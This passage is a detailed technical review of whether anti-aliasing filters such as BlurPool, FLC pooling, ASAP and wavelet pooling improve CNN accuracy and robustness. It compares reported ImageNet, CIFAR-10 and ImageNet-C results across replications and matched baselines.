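With shifted training images, most of this benefit disappeared. On shifted test images, the baseline scored 93.8 percent and the filtered networks between 93.2 and 93.7, depending on the filter. On unshifted images, the baseline scored 93.4 percent and the filtered networks between 93.1 and 93.9. There is no sign of a gain, but the losses are too small to take very seriously. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.25 points at this level of accuracy, and all six filtered networks again share one baseline.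 A DenseNet showed the same pattern. Stronger filters raised its accuracy from 93.0 to as much as 94.5 percent without shifted training images, but only from 94.4 to 94.6 percent with them.

Zhang describes the filter as built-in data augmentation, which fits these results well but does not explain the ImageNet gains. Standard ImageNet training already crops each image at a random position, so those networks had seen many shifted objects, and the filters still helped. The type of network does not explain the difference, since a VGG on ImageNet, which also subsamples only by max-pooling, gained 0.6 to 0.7 points.

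### Placement of the filter

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in 2021. They trained their own ResNet-50 baseline for 90 epochs (passes through the training images), used the same code for the filtered versions, and averaged the accuracy over three random seeds for each setting. They added filters at one type of location at a time. The baseline scored 76.49 percent, and the table gives the accuracy with three-weight filters.

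| Location of the filter | Before the layer | After the layer | Before and after | Filter and subsample first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 74.20 | 73.91 | 70.92 | 73.06 |
| First convolution | 76.18 | 76.10 | 75.76 | 75.27 |
| Max-pooling | 76.00 | 76.56 | 76.03 | 74.88 |
| Main path of strided blocks | 76.87 | 76.88 | 76.87 | 76.64 |
| Strided skip connections | 77.05 | 77.15 | 77.02 | – |

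A filter's effect on accuracy depends on where it is placed. Filtering the strided skip connections, whose 1-by-1 kernels cannot blur, raised accuracy by up to 0.7 points, and filtering the main path of the same blocks raised it by about 0.4. Filtering the first convolution lowered accuracy by at least 0.3 points, and filtering every layer lowered it by at least 2. Placing seven-weight filters before and after every layer lowered it by 15 points, to 61.5 percent.

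The last result doesn't count against anti-aliasing, because most layers of a ResNet-50 do not subsample, so a filter there removes detail without preventing any aliasing. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy from filtering at the first convolution to its 7-by-7 kernel, which can learn to blur without an added filter. That explains why the filter would be useless there, but not why it would lower accuracy. A more likely cause is that the filter removes fine detail before the rest of the network can use it.

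Filtering all the strided layers except the first convolution gave the best accuracy, 77.47 percent. The gain of 0.98 points is far larger than the variation between seeds, which was ±0.06 for the baseline and ±0.12 for the filtered network. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared 57 combinations of location, design and filter width on the same validation images used for the final score, which biases the best score slightly upward. Because results varied so little between seeds, this bias could account for only a small part of the gain.

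EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network in its family, gained much less, as the analysis of critical paths predicts. Its accuracy rose from 76.40 to 76.65 percent with three-weight filters and to 76.58 percent with five-weight filters. When training also included RandAugment, the three-weight filters raised accuracy from 76.98 to 77.17 percent, a gain about as large as the variation between seeds (±0.14 and ±0.10).

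### Stronger and more selective filters

Stronger filters do not consistently give higher accuracy, so less aliasing cannot fully explain the filters' effect on accuracy. In all nine of Zhang's ImageNet networks, shift consistency rose with every increase in filter width, but the two-weight filter was the most accurate in three networks, the three-weight filter in three, and the five-weight filter in the other three. *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022) repeated the comparison on AlexNet and ResNet with filter sizes from one to seven, and found that size three generally gave the best compromise between accuracy and consistency.

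FLC pooling is a more extreme case because it cuts off every frequency above the new limit and so adds no aliasing. Grabinski and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and clean accuracy fell from 95.08 to 94.66 percent when FLC pooling replaced the usual downsampling. The difference is 42 test images and may partly be chance, but FLC pooling did not improve accuracy.

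The natural explanation is the trade-off between reducing aliasing and preserving detail, and the wavelet study supports it. That study replaced the blur in some first-layer channels with the modulus of complex wavelet responses, which stays fairly stable under shifts but still captures fine texture. The resulting networks were more accurate than equally consistent networks that used blurring.

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, tried to preserve more detail with an adaptive filter. A small trainable block examines the feature map and predicts a separate set of blur weights for each position and for each of eight groups of channels. The weights are positive and add up to one. The layer can then blur a noisy background heavily and an important edge only lightly. They trained ResNet-101 with the same schedule in each case:

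| Filter in ResNet-101 | 3-by-3 | 5-by-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| Fixed blur | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Adaptive filter | 79.0 | 78.6 |

The fixed 3-by-3 filter raised accuracy by 0.7 points, close to Zhang's result for the same network. The fixed 5-by-5 filter gave no improvement, whereas Zhang found a gain of about half a point.

The adaptive filter's larger gain is weak evidence about aliasing. Vasconcelos and colleagues object that the layer adds trainable weights and nonlinear steps, which increase what the network can compute. Positive weights that add up to one also do not guarantee a low-pass filter, because if all the weight falls on a single position, every frequency passes at full strength.

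Zou and colleagues tested the effect of network size using ResNet-18 on smaller, 112-by-112 images. The plain network scored 66.5 percent and the adaptive one 68.0. A widened network with no filters and slightly more weights than the adaptive one (12.9 million against 12.6 million) scored 67.7. Extra capacity could account for 1.2 points of the adaptive network's 1.5-point gain.

In the same experiment, a fixed Gaussian blur raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.6 to 2.0 points for ResNet-18 in Zhang's study. The smaller images in this experiment may explain the difference, since they have less detail to spare, but Zhang's off-the-shelf baseline could also have contributed. A filter predicted once for the whole image also raised accuracy by 0.2 points, even though shift consistency fell from 79.1 to 78.7 percent, so small gains in accuracy evidently do not require more stable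 labels.

### Other explanations for the gains

Zhang suggested that filtering works as regularisation, which means any restriction that stops a network from fitting quirks of its training images. Regularisation should help large networks most, because they overfit most easily. Zhang's ResNets show the reverse:

| Network | Gain on ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
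| ResNet-50 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

Smaller networks make more errors, so they have more to gain, but this does not fully explain the trend. The best filter also removed a larger share of ResNet-18's errors (6.4 percent) than of ResNet-101's (3.4 percent).

In the three-seed experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, the anti-aliasing filters raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.98 points without RandAugment and by 1.47 points with it, from 77.38 to 78.85 percent. This is also not what we would expect from a regulariser, which should add less when training already includes another one such as RandAugment.

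The results from longer training do not favour the regularisation account either. Longer training gives a network more time to overfit, so a regulariser should help more. But when Vasconcelos and colleagues trained for 180 epochs instead of 90, the gain without RandAugment shrank to 0.4 points. The longer schedule raised the baseline by 0.9 points and the filtered network by only 0.3, so part of the benefit at 90 epochs may have been faster learning. Faster learning cannot be the full explanation, because with RandAugment the gain at 180 epochs was still 1.1 points.

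A filter also widens the receptive field, the area of the input that each output depends on, and this might improve accuracy regardless of aliasing. The last column of the placement table is meant to test this. In that column, the trainable kernel is applied to a map that the filter has already shrunk. Accuracy fell when the filter was added at the first convolution or at max-pooling, and rose by only 0.15 points when it was added in the main path of the strided blocks. Vasconcelos and colleagues had already concluded from their 2020 experiments that a larger receptive field lowers performance.

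The test is confounded because working on the coarser grid also removes fine detail from the kernel's input. More importantly, it omits the strided skip connections, where filtering helped most. Their kernels are 1-by-1, so there is nothing to enlarge and the design would be identical to filtering before the layer. Yet filtering changes the receptive field most in these connections. An unfiltered skip connection uses one position in four, while one with a 3-by-3 blur uses all of them. The gain could therefore come from removing aliasing or from using the positions that would otherwise be discarded. A trainable 3-by-3 kernel in the skip connection, which could learn something other than a blur, would help to separate the two explanations.

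**Smoother gradients.** During training, a blur also spreads the gradients over neighbouring positions. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering after a convolution works slightly better than filtering before it. The algebra does not support them. With B for the blur, K for the trainable convolution and S for subsampling, the two designs compute

S(B(K(x))) and S(K(B(x)))

Convolutions can be applied in either order with the same result, so B(K(x)) = K(B(x)) except near the edges of the map. If no other operation comes between them, the two designs are the same function of the trainable weights and must have the same gradients. As expected, across the three convolutional locations and three filter widths, the two designs differed by at most 0.10 points in eight cases and by 0.24 in the ninth. These differences indicate how much noise there is in a three-seed average.

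Blurred gradients could still contribute to the gain both designs share. Testing this would require a layer that blurs only the gradients or only the feature maps, which none of these experiments included.

For max-pooling, the order of the filter and the max matters, because taking a maximum is not a convolution. Accuracy was 76.56 percent with the filter after the max and 76.00 percent with it before. Zhang found the same on CIFAR-10, where moving the widest blur from after the max to before it lowered accuracy from 93.2 to 92.6 percent. This fits the theory, since the max can create new high frequencies that an earlier blur cannot remove.

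**Extra computation.** Zhang's dense convolutions take four times the computation of ordinary convolutions with stride 2. Filtering before the convolution instead of after it gives practically the same accuracy, and the convolution then needs to run only at the positions that subsampling keeps.

MosaicML, which developed the training library Composer, tried both orders on ResNet-50. *BlurPool*, the library's guide to the method, reports that running the convolution densely added roughly 0.1 points of accuracy and slowed training by about 10 percent. The guide describes this as anecdotal, and the accuracy difference is within the noise.

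Zhang's design has a ReLU between the convolution and the blur, so dense computation does produce different values. Vasconcelos and colleagues retrained that design for 90 epochs alongside their own. In this comparison, their baseline scored 76.7 percent, Zhang's design 77.2 percent and their own design 77.5 percent. The additional computation in Zhang's design brought no visible advantage, even though the Vasconcelos design used fewer and smaller filters.

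### Replications and stronger baselines

The most useful independent replication is *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020), by Lee, Won and colleagues at the South Korean company NAVER. They trained their own ResNet-50 baseline, added Zhang's filters to it, and then repeated the test on much stronger networks. The table shows their results alongside the others for ResNet-50 and its variants.

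| Comparison | Without filters | With filters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 76.16 | 76.81–77.04 | 0.65–0.88 |
| Zhang's design, retrained by Vasconcelos and colleagues | 76.7 | 77.2 | 0.5 |
| Zhang's design, retrained by Lee and colleagues | 76.30 | 76.67–76.84 | 0.37–0.54 |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, 90 epochs | 76.49 | 77.47 | 0.98 |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, 180 epochs | 77.36 | 77.76 | 0.40 |
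| Lee and colleagues, improved architecture | 79.27 | 79.39 | 0.12 |
| Lee and colleagues, improved architecture and training | 82.44 | 82.69 | 0.25 |

Both replications of Zhang's design found a gain of about half a percentage point, somewhat smaller than the original. Zhang's baseline was also the lowest, which suggests that its weakness inflated the original gain a little. A different learning-rate schedule alone raised Lee and colleagues' baseline from 76.30 to 76.87 percent, slightly more than the filters did.

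Vasconcelos and colleagues' runs with different random seeds suggest that the accuracy of a single training run varies by about 0.1 points. If so, the difference between two single runs varies by about 0.14 points. A gain of half a point is clearly larger than that. The gain of 0.12 points on the improved architecture could be chance, and the gain of 0.25 points with improved training is at most weak evidence of a real improvement. In these last two cases, the network also processed 13 percent fewer images per second with the filters.

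The gain might have shrunk because modern training makes the filters redundant, or because the stronger baseline had already reduced its worst aliasing. The improved networks of Lee and colleagues used a variant called ResNet-D, which puts a 2-by-2 average pooling layer before the 1-by-1 convolution in each strided skip connection. This pooling adds a crude blur where Vasconcelos and colleagues found filtering most valuable. ResNet-D also moves the stride in the main path from the first convolution of the block to the second, a 3-by-3 kernel that can learn to blur. ResNet-D raised accuracy by 0.5 points, but that gain may not all come from the pooling, because ResNet-D also replaced the first 7-by-7 convolution.

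Lee and colleagues disagree with Vasconcelos and colleagues about the skip connections. When Lee and colleagues removed the filters from the skip connections of the ordinary ResNet-50 and kept the others, accuracy barely changed (76.83 and 76.84 percent). Vasconcelos and colleagues instead added skip filters to a network that had no others, so filtering one of the two paths may achieve much of what filtering both would. Still, the disagreement makes it less certain that the skip connections are the source of the gain. The two groups agree that filtering at max-pooling matters less. It raised accuracy by 0.17 points in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and MosaicML saw no major effect.

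The filters did not reliably improve results on other tasks. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their improved network to recognise dishes in food photographs, it scored 90.37 percent with the filters and 90.15 percent without them. On a product-search task, the filters lowered the score from 85.2 to 85.1 percent.

### Modern training recipes and recent work

Better training has since raised accuracy far more than filters did. PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* trains an ordinary ResNet-50 to 80.9 percent without changing its architecture, 4.7 points above the PyTorch model Zhang used as a baseline. Small networks improved by a similar amount. Hugging Face's *Trick or ResNet Treat* reports 73 to 74 percent for ResNet-18 and 77 to 78 percent for ResNet-34, while Zhang's best filtered versions scored 71.7 and 74.5 percent.

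Filters remain common in strong models, but this is poor evidence that they help. MosaicML's *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* describes three training recipes for ResNet-50, all with BlurPool, and the longest reached 81.0 percent accuracy, averaged over five seeds. That is 0.1 points above PyTorch's unfiltered network, but the recipes differ in so many other ways that the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect. MosaicML tested several other ingredients by changing them one at a time, but not BlurPool.

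The release notes of the public model library timm, as copied on OpenI, list an anti-aliased ResNet variant with 87.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet as the best ResNet-family network known to their author. Again, there is no matching network without filters to compare it with. A related model, described in Hugging Face's *Model card for seresnextaa101d_32x8d.ah_in1k*, uses the weakest blur, [1,1], and, like ResNet-D, already applies average pooling in its skip connections.

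Improving consistency without reducing accuracy is an open problem, according to Zhang in *Antialiased CNNs*, the software library that accompanies the 2019 paper. Recent papers have tended to use the filters for purposes other than accuracy. For example, *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) adds ASAP and BlurPool to networks designed to give explainable diagnoses, in order to remove artefacts.

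*UNet-AF* (2026) offers a controlled comparison, though in image restoration rather than classification. It adds its modifications one at a time and measures how closely the output matches the true image, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. Adding BlurPool last barely changed this ratio, from 32.24 to 32.22 decibels, but raised the score for equivariance to shifts from 46.33 to 81.63.

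## Accuracy on corrupted and newly collected images

On ordinary test images, anti-aliasing filters raise accuracy by about one percentage point at most, while better training raises it by several. Anti-aliasing may matter more on images that differ from the training set, because changing an image's fine detail also changes its aliases.

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that networks come to rely on aliasing artefacts and that the artefacts hide useful features during training. If networks rely on artefacts, filters should help more on corrupted images than on clean ones. If aliasing only hides useful features, a filtered network should be more accurate on all images, and its gain on corrupted images might be no larger than that of any other network with the same clean accuracy. Lower error on corrupted images can therefore show that networks rely on artefacts only if the improvement exceeds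 what the gain in clean accuracy predicts.

### BlurPool on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

In 2019 Zhang tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.4 without a filter to 75.2, 73.7 and 73.4 with filters of two, three and five weights. Without the adjustment for AlexNet, the average error fell from 60.6 to 58.1 percent with the five-weight filter. The table averages these unadjusted errors by type of corruption.

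| Images | Error without filter (%) | Error with five-weight filter (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 71.3 | 66.9 | 4.4 |
| Blur | 65.0 | 63.6 | 1.4 |
| Weather | 54.1 | 52.5 | 1.6 |
| Digital | 54.5 | 51.8 | 2.7 |
| Clean | 23.8 | 23.0 | 0.9 |

The filter lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions. On the other two, motion blur and elastic distortion, the error rose by less than 0.2 points. The error fell by 4.4 points on pixelation, as much as on noise, and by 3.5 points on JPEG compression.

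Noise and pixelation add sharp variation to an image, so it makes sense that a low-pass filter helps with them. Zhang found the improvement on blurred images more surprising, since these have less fine detail to alias. But that improvement is small enough that higher accuracy on clean images could explain it.

On the image sequences of ImageNet-P, the normalised flip rate fell from 58.0 to 51.2 with the five-weight filter. The network changed its label between consecutive frames 6.9 percent of the time with the filter, compared with 7.9 percent without it.

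Some of this improvement is the stability under shifts that the filter was meant to provide. The flip rate fell by 22 percent on sequences that move the image sideways, one of the ten types. Rotation, tilting and scaling also move edges across the sampling grid, and their flip rates fell by 14 to 17 percent. Across the six types with noise, blur or simulated weather, the average flip rate fell by 11 percent. The flip rate rose only for brightness, from 3.03 to 3.15 percent. Brightening an image mostly adds a constant, which a low-pass filter leaves unchanged, so there was little reason to expect a benefit.

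### How much clean accuracy predicts

More accurate networks usually do better on corrupted images too. The 2023 ASAP paper by Grabinski and colleagues lets us estimate by how much, because it reports both accuracies for five unfiltered networks from PyTorch:

| Unfiltered network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.56 | 34.37 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.36 | 34.13 |
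| ResNet-50 | 75.85 | 40.80 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.25 | 46.09 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.29 | 45.23 |

In a straight-line fit to these data, accuracy on corrupted images rises by about 1.4 points for each point of accuracy on clean images. Zhang's five-weight filter raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.9 points, which corresponds to a predicted gain of 1.2 points on corrupted images. The measured gain was 2.4 points, so the fit leaves about half of it unexplained.

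This measure is rough because it relies on only five networks, some of which lie almost two points off the line. The excess of 1.2 points is therefore suggestive at most, especially since Zhang compared a newly trained network with a pretrained one.

### A baseline from the same code

Vasconcelos and colleagues report an mCE improvement of 6.7 points, more than twice Zhang's. Their ResNet-50, which has filters at every strided layer except the first convolution, reached an mCE of 70.0 after 90 epochs of training. They compare this with 76.7, the score published for ResNet-50 when ImageNet-C was introduced.

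The paper's appendix contains a fairer baseline, an unfiltered ResNet-50 trained for 180 epochs with the paper's own code, which scored 71.2. So 5.5 of the 6.7 points of improvement came without any anti-aliasing filter. The unfiltered network also did better than Zhang's best BlurPool network.

The unfiltered network had a clean error of 22.6 percent, against 23.9 for the published one. The yardstick predicts that this difference would raise average corrupted accuracy by 1.8 points. In Zhang's results, which include both scores for the same networks, one point of mCE corresponds to about 0.8 points of average error, so the predicted gain is a little over two points of mCE. More than three points of the mCE difference must come from something else in the training or the handling of images. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not say what, but an effect this large is a reason for caution about every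 study that compares newly trained filtered networks with somebody else's baseline.

That leaves a difference of 1.2 points of mCE between the filtered network and the unfiltered one from the same code. Clean accuracy cannot explain this difference, because their clean errors are almost equal (22.5 and 22.6 percent). The unfiltered network also had the advantage of training for twice as long. An unfiltered network trained for 90 epochs would probably have scored worse than 71.2, but the paper reports no corruption results for one.

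The difference also depends on where the filters are placed. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested six placements, and the mCE ranged from 70.0 to 72.0. One version with filters at two kinds of location had the same clean error as the best version, 22.5 percent, but its mCE was 70.9, only 0.3 points better than the unfiltered baseline. Each score comes from a single network, the one with the median clean accuracy among three training runs.

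### Results by type of corruption

The table lists the corruption errors, relative to AlexNet's, for five versions of ResNet-50. The first column of numbers is for the published baseline. The others are for networks that Vasconcelos and colleagues trained, including the two with RandAugment, which they trained for 180 epochs.

| Corruption | Published, no filters | Own code, no filters, 180 epochs | Filters, 90 epochs | RandAugment | RandAugment and filters |
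|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 70 | 68 | 60 | 59 |
| Shot noise | 82 | 72 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 83 | 72 | 70 | 60 | 61 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 71 | 72 | 70 | 70 |
| Glass blur | 89 | 87 | 85 | 90 | 84 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 79 | 82 | 76 | 75 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 76 | 75 | 80 | 76 |
| Snow | 78 | 73 | 72 | 70 | 69 |
| Frost | 75 | 69 | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Fog | 66 | 51 | 50 | 44 | 41 |
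| Brightness | 57 | 53 | 52 | 50 | 48 |
| Contrast | 71 | 66 | 66 | 57 | 55 |
| Elastic distortion | 85 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 80 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 81 | 81 | 86 | 82 |
| JPEG compression | 77 | 67 | 66 | 64 | 61 |
| **mCE** | 76.7 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| **Clean error (%)** | 23.9 | 22.6 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 21.6 |

The filtered network trained for 90 epochs scores 81 on pixelation, which is worse than the published baseline's 77. The unfiltered network from the same code also scores 81, so the filters had no visible effect on pixelation here, and some other feature of the training code caused the worse score. In Zhang's experiments, filters considerably reduced the error on pixelated images.

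The result on motion blur is harder to dismiss. The filtered network scores 82, worse than the unfiltered network from the same code (79) and the published one (78). But networks with the filters in the other five placements scored between 78 and 80, so the 82 may reflect chance variation in one training run. The same may be true of frost, where the filtered network scores 62, seven points better than the unfiltered network from the same code, while the other placements scored between 67 and 69. Frost accounts for almost half of the filtered network's total advantage over that unfiltered network.

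The baseline problem is clearest on images corrupted with fog. The filtered network beats the published score by 16 points, but the unfiltered network also beats it by 15, so filtering itself adds only about one point.

The two networks trained with RandAugment are the most closely matched. They used the same code and number of epochs, and the filters lowered the mCE from 67.4 to 65.5. Vasconcelos and colleagues left contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes out of RandAugment because these overlap with the corruptions in the test.

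Filtering only the strided skip connections lowered the mCE to 66.2. Adding filters at max-pooling lowered it further to 65.2, slightly better than filtering all three kinds of location. This fits the idea that the skip connections matter most, though differences of a few tenths of a point between single networks are weak evidence.

With RandAugment, the filters reduced errors most on glass blur (6 points), zoom blur and pixelation (4 points each). They hardly changed the errors on noise, where BlurPool had helped most in Zhang's results. RandAugment had already lowered the noise errors by 10 to 14 points, so there may have been less error left for the filters to remove. It had also raised the errors on glass blur, zoom blur and pixelation, and the filters reversed much of that increase.

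Vasconcelos and colleagues write that combining filters with augmentation improves all 15 categories, but in their table the combination scores 82 on pixelation, which is worse than either unfiltered network trained without augmentation.

They also ran the comparison with Swish, a smooth nonlinearity, in place of ReLU. With RandAugment and Swish, the filters lowered the mCE from 66.9 to 64.9 and the clean error from 21.9 to 21.2 percent. None of the 15 corruption errors rose. The effect is more likely to be real because the mCE fell by about two points in both pairs of networks.

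RandAugment alone had a larger effect than the filters. It lowered the mCE of the unfiltered ResNet-50 by 3.8 points while its clean error rose slightly, so better clean accuracy cannot explain the improvement. A method that trains on adversarially generated noise reached an mCE of 63.0, with errors of about 40 on the three types of noise, but its clean error was 23.9 percent. Filters are a useful addition to such methods because they also improve clean accuracy.

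### Why filters reduce noise

Filters can make a network more robust to noise even if it has never learned to rely on aliasing artefacts. Suppose every position in a feature map carries independent noise with variance σ². Subsampling alone leaves the variance at σ², because each surviving value is as noisy as before. If a filter with weights w comes first, the variance becomes

σ² · Σ w²

In two dimensions, Σ w² is 0.14 for the [1,2,1]/4 filter and 0.07 for [1,4,6,4,1]/16. An ideal low-pass filter for stride 2 keeps a quarter of the two-dimensional spectrum and so a quarter of the variance.

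The binomial filters remove more noise than perfect anti-aliasing would, because they also weaken frequencies that the downsampled feature map could have represented without distortion. Some of BlurPool's benefit on noisy images therefore comes from ordinary smoothing, which would help even if nothing aliased.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) measured the effect of individual design choices separately under Gaussian noise and found a similar rule. The noise energy in the output falls with the square of the anti-aliased downsampling factor, so downsampling by two leaves a quarter of the energy, as the calculation for an ideal filter predicts. The energy also falls with the square of the width of the stem kernel, the kernel of the network's first convolution. The study uses these rules to explain why larger stem kernels and smaller input images make networks more robust to noise.

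Neither Zhang nor Vasconcelos and colleagues filtered ResNet-50's first convolution, but it may be one of the more useful places for a filter when images are noisy, because noise enters the network there.

### Wavelet pooling

Li, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification*, filter the first convolution as well. They replace every downsampling layer with a discrete wavelet transform, which splits a feature map into four half-sized maps. One holds the slow variation, and the other three hold horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The network keeps the slow map and discards the rest:

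X_low = L X Lᵀ

where X is the feature map and each row of the matrix L contains the wavelet's low-pass filter, moved two positions from the row above. The multiplication therefore filters and subsamples in one step. For the simplest wavelet, called Haar, the filter is [1,1]/√2. Wavelet pooling with Haar is the same as averaging 2-by-2 blocks and doubling the result, so apart from the scale it equals BlurPool with its two-weight filter. The main difference from Zhang's design is in max-pooling, where Li and colleagues drop the max altogether.

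The follow-up paper, *WaveCNet* (2021), reports the mCE for the three noise corruptions alone. For ResNet-18, the mCE fell from 88.97 to 80.38 with one of the symmetric Cohen wavelets, and clean accuracy rose from 69.76 to 71.62 percent.

Clean accuracy explains only part of this. An ordinary ResNet-34 is 3.5 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18 on clean images, and its noise mCE is 83.10. The wavelet ResNet-18 did better than ResNet-34 on noisy images even though it was less accurate on clean ones.

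The long, asymmetric Daubechies wavelet filters lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 by up to 2.2 points, and the longest also lowered that of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Yet *WaveCNet* reports that every wavelet it tested made these three networks more robust to noise, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the gain in robustness in the cases where clean accuracy fell.

The long Daubechies filters are sharper low-pass filters than Haar, so they should allow less aliasing. Their poor accuracy on clean images is further evidence that suppressing aliasing more strongly does not by itself give better features. Li and colleagues blame the filters' asymmetry. The filters also contain negative weights, which cause ringing.

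Removing noise from the input reduced errors on noisy images much less than filtering inside the network, at least with the simple method tested in *WaveCNet*. This method split each noisy image with a wavelet transform, shrank the small values in the detail maps towards zero and reassembled the image. It lowered the noise mCE of an unfiltered ResNet-18 by 1.2 points, while wavelet pooling lowered it by 8.6.

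Wavelet pooling raised the clean accuracy of a 16-layer VGG network by up to a point but did not make it significantly more robust to noise. The unfiltered VGG was already 4.5 points worse than ResNet-34 on noise, though their clean accuracy was almost the same. *WaveCNet* suggests that VGG may be a poor architecture for noisy images. All of these comparisons use PyTorch's ready-made networks as baselines, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

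### FLC pooling and ASAP

FLC pooling is a more direct test of aliasing than BlurPool because it does not weaken the frequencies below the new limit. In their 2022 paper on the method, Grabinski and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. With FLC pooling, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 74.38 to 74.70 percent, while clean accuracy fell by 0.42 percentage points. They call both changes marginal and conclude that removing aliasing alone does not make a network robust.

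The ASAP paper repeated the test a year later with four types of network, each trained from five random seeds. It used the same training settings for the filtered and unfiltered networks.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Corrupted accuracy, unfiltered (%) | FLC pooling (%) | ASAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.93 ± 0.45 | 78.59 ± 0.29 | 78.68 ± 0.19 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 77.08 ± 0.38 | 79.33 ± 0.43 | 79.90 ± 0.37 |
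| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 75.67 ± 0.46 | 78.34 ± 0.61 | 78.91 ± 0.70 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.33 ± 0.90 | 71.43 ± 0.38 | 71.57 ± 0.52 |

The three ResNets gained 1.7 to 3.2 points on corrupted images, several times the variation between seeds, while their clean accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. Because training was also matched and runs were repeated, this is the best evidence that removing aliasing improves accuracy on corrupted images beyond improving the network in general.

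FLC pooling added 2.7 points in this test but only 0.3 in the 2022 test, which is odd because both used the same kind of network, a PreAct-ResNet-18. The training recipe had changed, and the unfiltered network's clean accuracy had fallen from 95.1 percent to 92.9. The effect of FLC pooling may depend on the recipe and shrink when training is better, as the gains in clean accuracy do. Chance could also have played a part, since the earlier paper reports no repeated runs.

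In the ASAP paper's results, FLC pooling provides most of the gain in robustness to common corruptions for all three ResNets, and ASAP exceeds it by at most 0.6 points. These results do not support the paper's abstract, which describes FLC pooling as lacking this robustness.

ASAP's small advantage over FLC pooling suggests that the robustness comes mostly from deleting the frequencies that would have aliased, rather than from smoothing. If the noise is independent, ASAP's additional window halves the noise variance that FLC pooling lets through, from 0.25σ² to about 0.13σ², so ASAP should have been clearly better if smoothing were the main cause. This inference is loose because only some of the corruptions are noise and ASAP also weakens useful detail.

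MobileNet-v2 gained practically nothing. Like VGG and EfficientNet, it has no strided skip connections, where ResNets subsample without any chance to blur. This difference may not explain why the ResNets benefit and the others do not, because DenseNet has no strided skip connections either, and *WaveCNet* reports that wavelet pooling made DenseNet more robust to noise.

On ImageNet-C, the gains are much larger. ASAP raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 40.80 to 50.76 percent, and FLC pooling raised it to 50.51. Because of limited computing power, Grabinski and colleagues trained only one network of each type. They took the unfiltered networks ready-made from PyTorch, so the baseline problem applies here too. The evaluation may also differ between studies, since PyTorch's ResNet-50 scores 40.8 percent here and 39.4 percent in Zhang's paper.

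The comparison between ASAP and FLC pooling is more reliable because the same group trained both. ASAP was more accurate on corrupted images for all five types of network, but by only 0.1 to 0.5 points.

### Gains beyond the yardstick

The next table applies the yardstick of 1.4 points per point of clean accuracy to the ImageNet-C results. Vasconcelos and colleagues report mCE, which the table converts to average error at roughly 0.8 points per point of mCE.

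| Filtered network | Gain in clean accuracy | Predicted gain on ImageNet-C | Measured gain | Source of the unfiltered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BlurPool | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Ready-made |
| ResNet-50, filters at strided layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Same code, twice the epochs |
| The same with RandAugment | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | Same code |
| The same with RandAugment and Swish | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Same code |
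| ResNet-18, ASAP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | Ready-made |
| ResNet-50, ASAP | 1.3 | 1.8 | 10.0 | Ready-made |
| ResNet-101, ASAP | 0.9 | 1.2 | 7.0 | Ready-made |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2, ASAP | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 | Ready-made |
| MobileNet-v2, ASAP | −4.5 | −6.3 | 1.0 | Ready-made |

The measured gain is within a point of the prediction when both networks come from the same code, and far exceeds it only when the baseline is ready-made. ASAP may be that much better than the small filters, but switching code without adding any filters improved mCE by 5.5 points, so we can't tell from these results how much of the extra gain is due to ASAP. An unfiltered ResNet-50, trained by the same group with the same code, would help a lot to separate the two effects.

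The small excesses are also hard to interpret because accuracy varies between training runs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the accuracy of the unfiltered networks varied between seeds by about 0.1 points on clean images and 0.4 to 0.9 points on corrupted ones. If ImageNet networks vary similarly, an excess of half a point or a point from a single run could easily be due to chance.

The ImageNet-C results are therefore compatible with both hypotheses. The best evidence for the claim that networks rely on aliasing artefacts comes from CIFAR-10, where the images are tiny. But those results would look the same if the network had not learned to depend on artefacts and the filters only stopped the noise from folding into low frequencies at test time.

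### Newly collected photographs, drawings and video frames

Synthetic corruptions mostly alter the fine detail of an image, which a low-pass filter is well suited to handle. Natural changes are usually more complicated. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two of these, using ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs collected in 2019 by a procedure similar to ImageNet's. ImageNet-R contains sketches, paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

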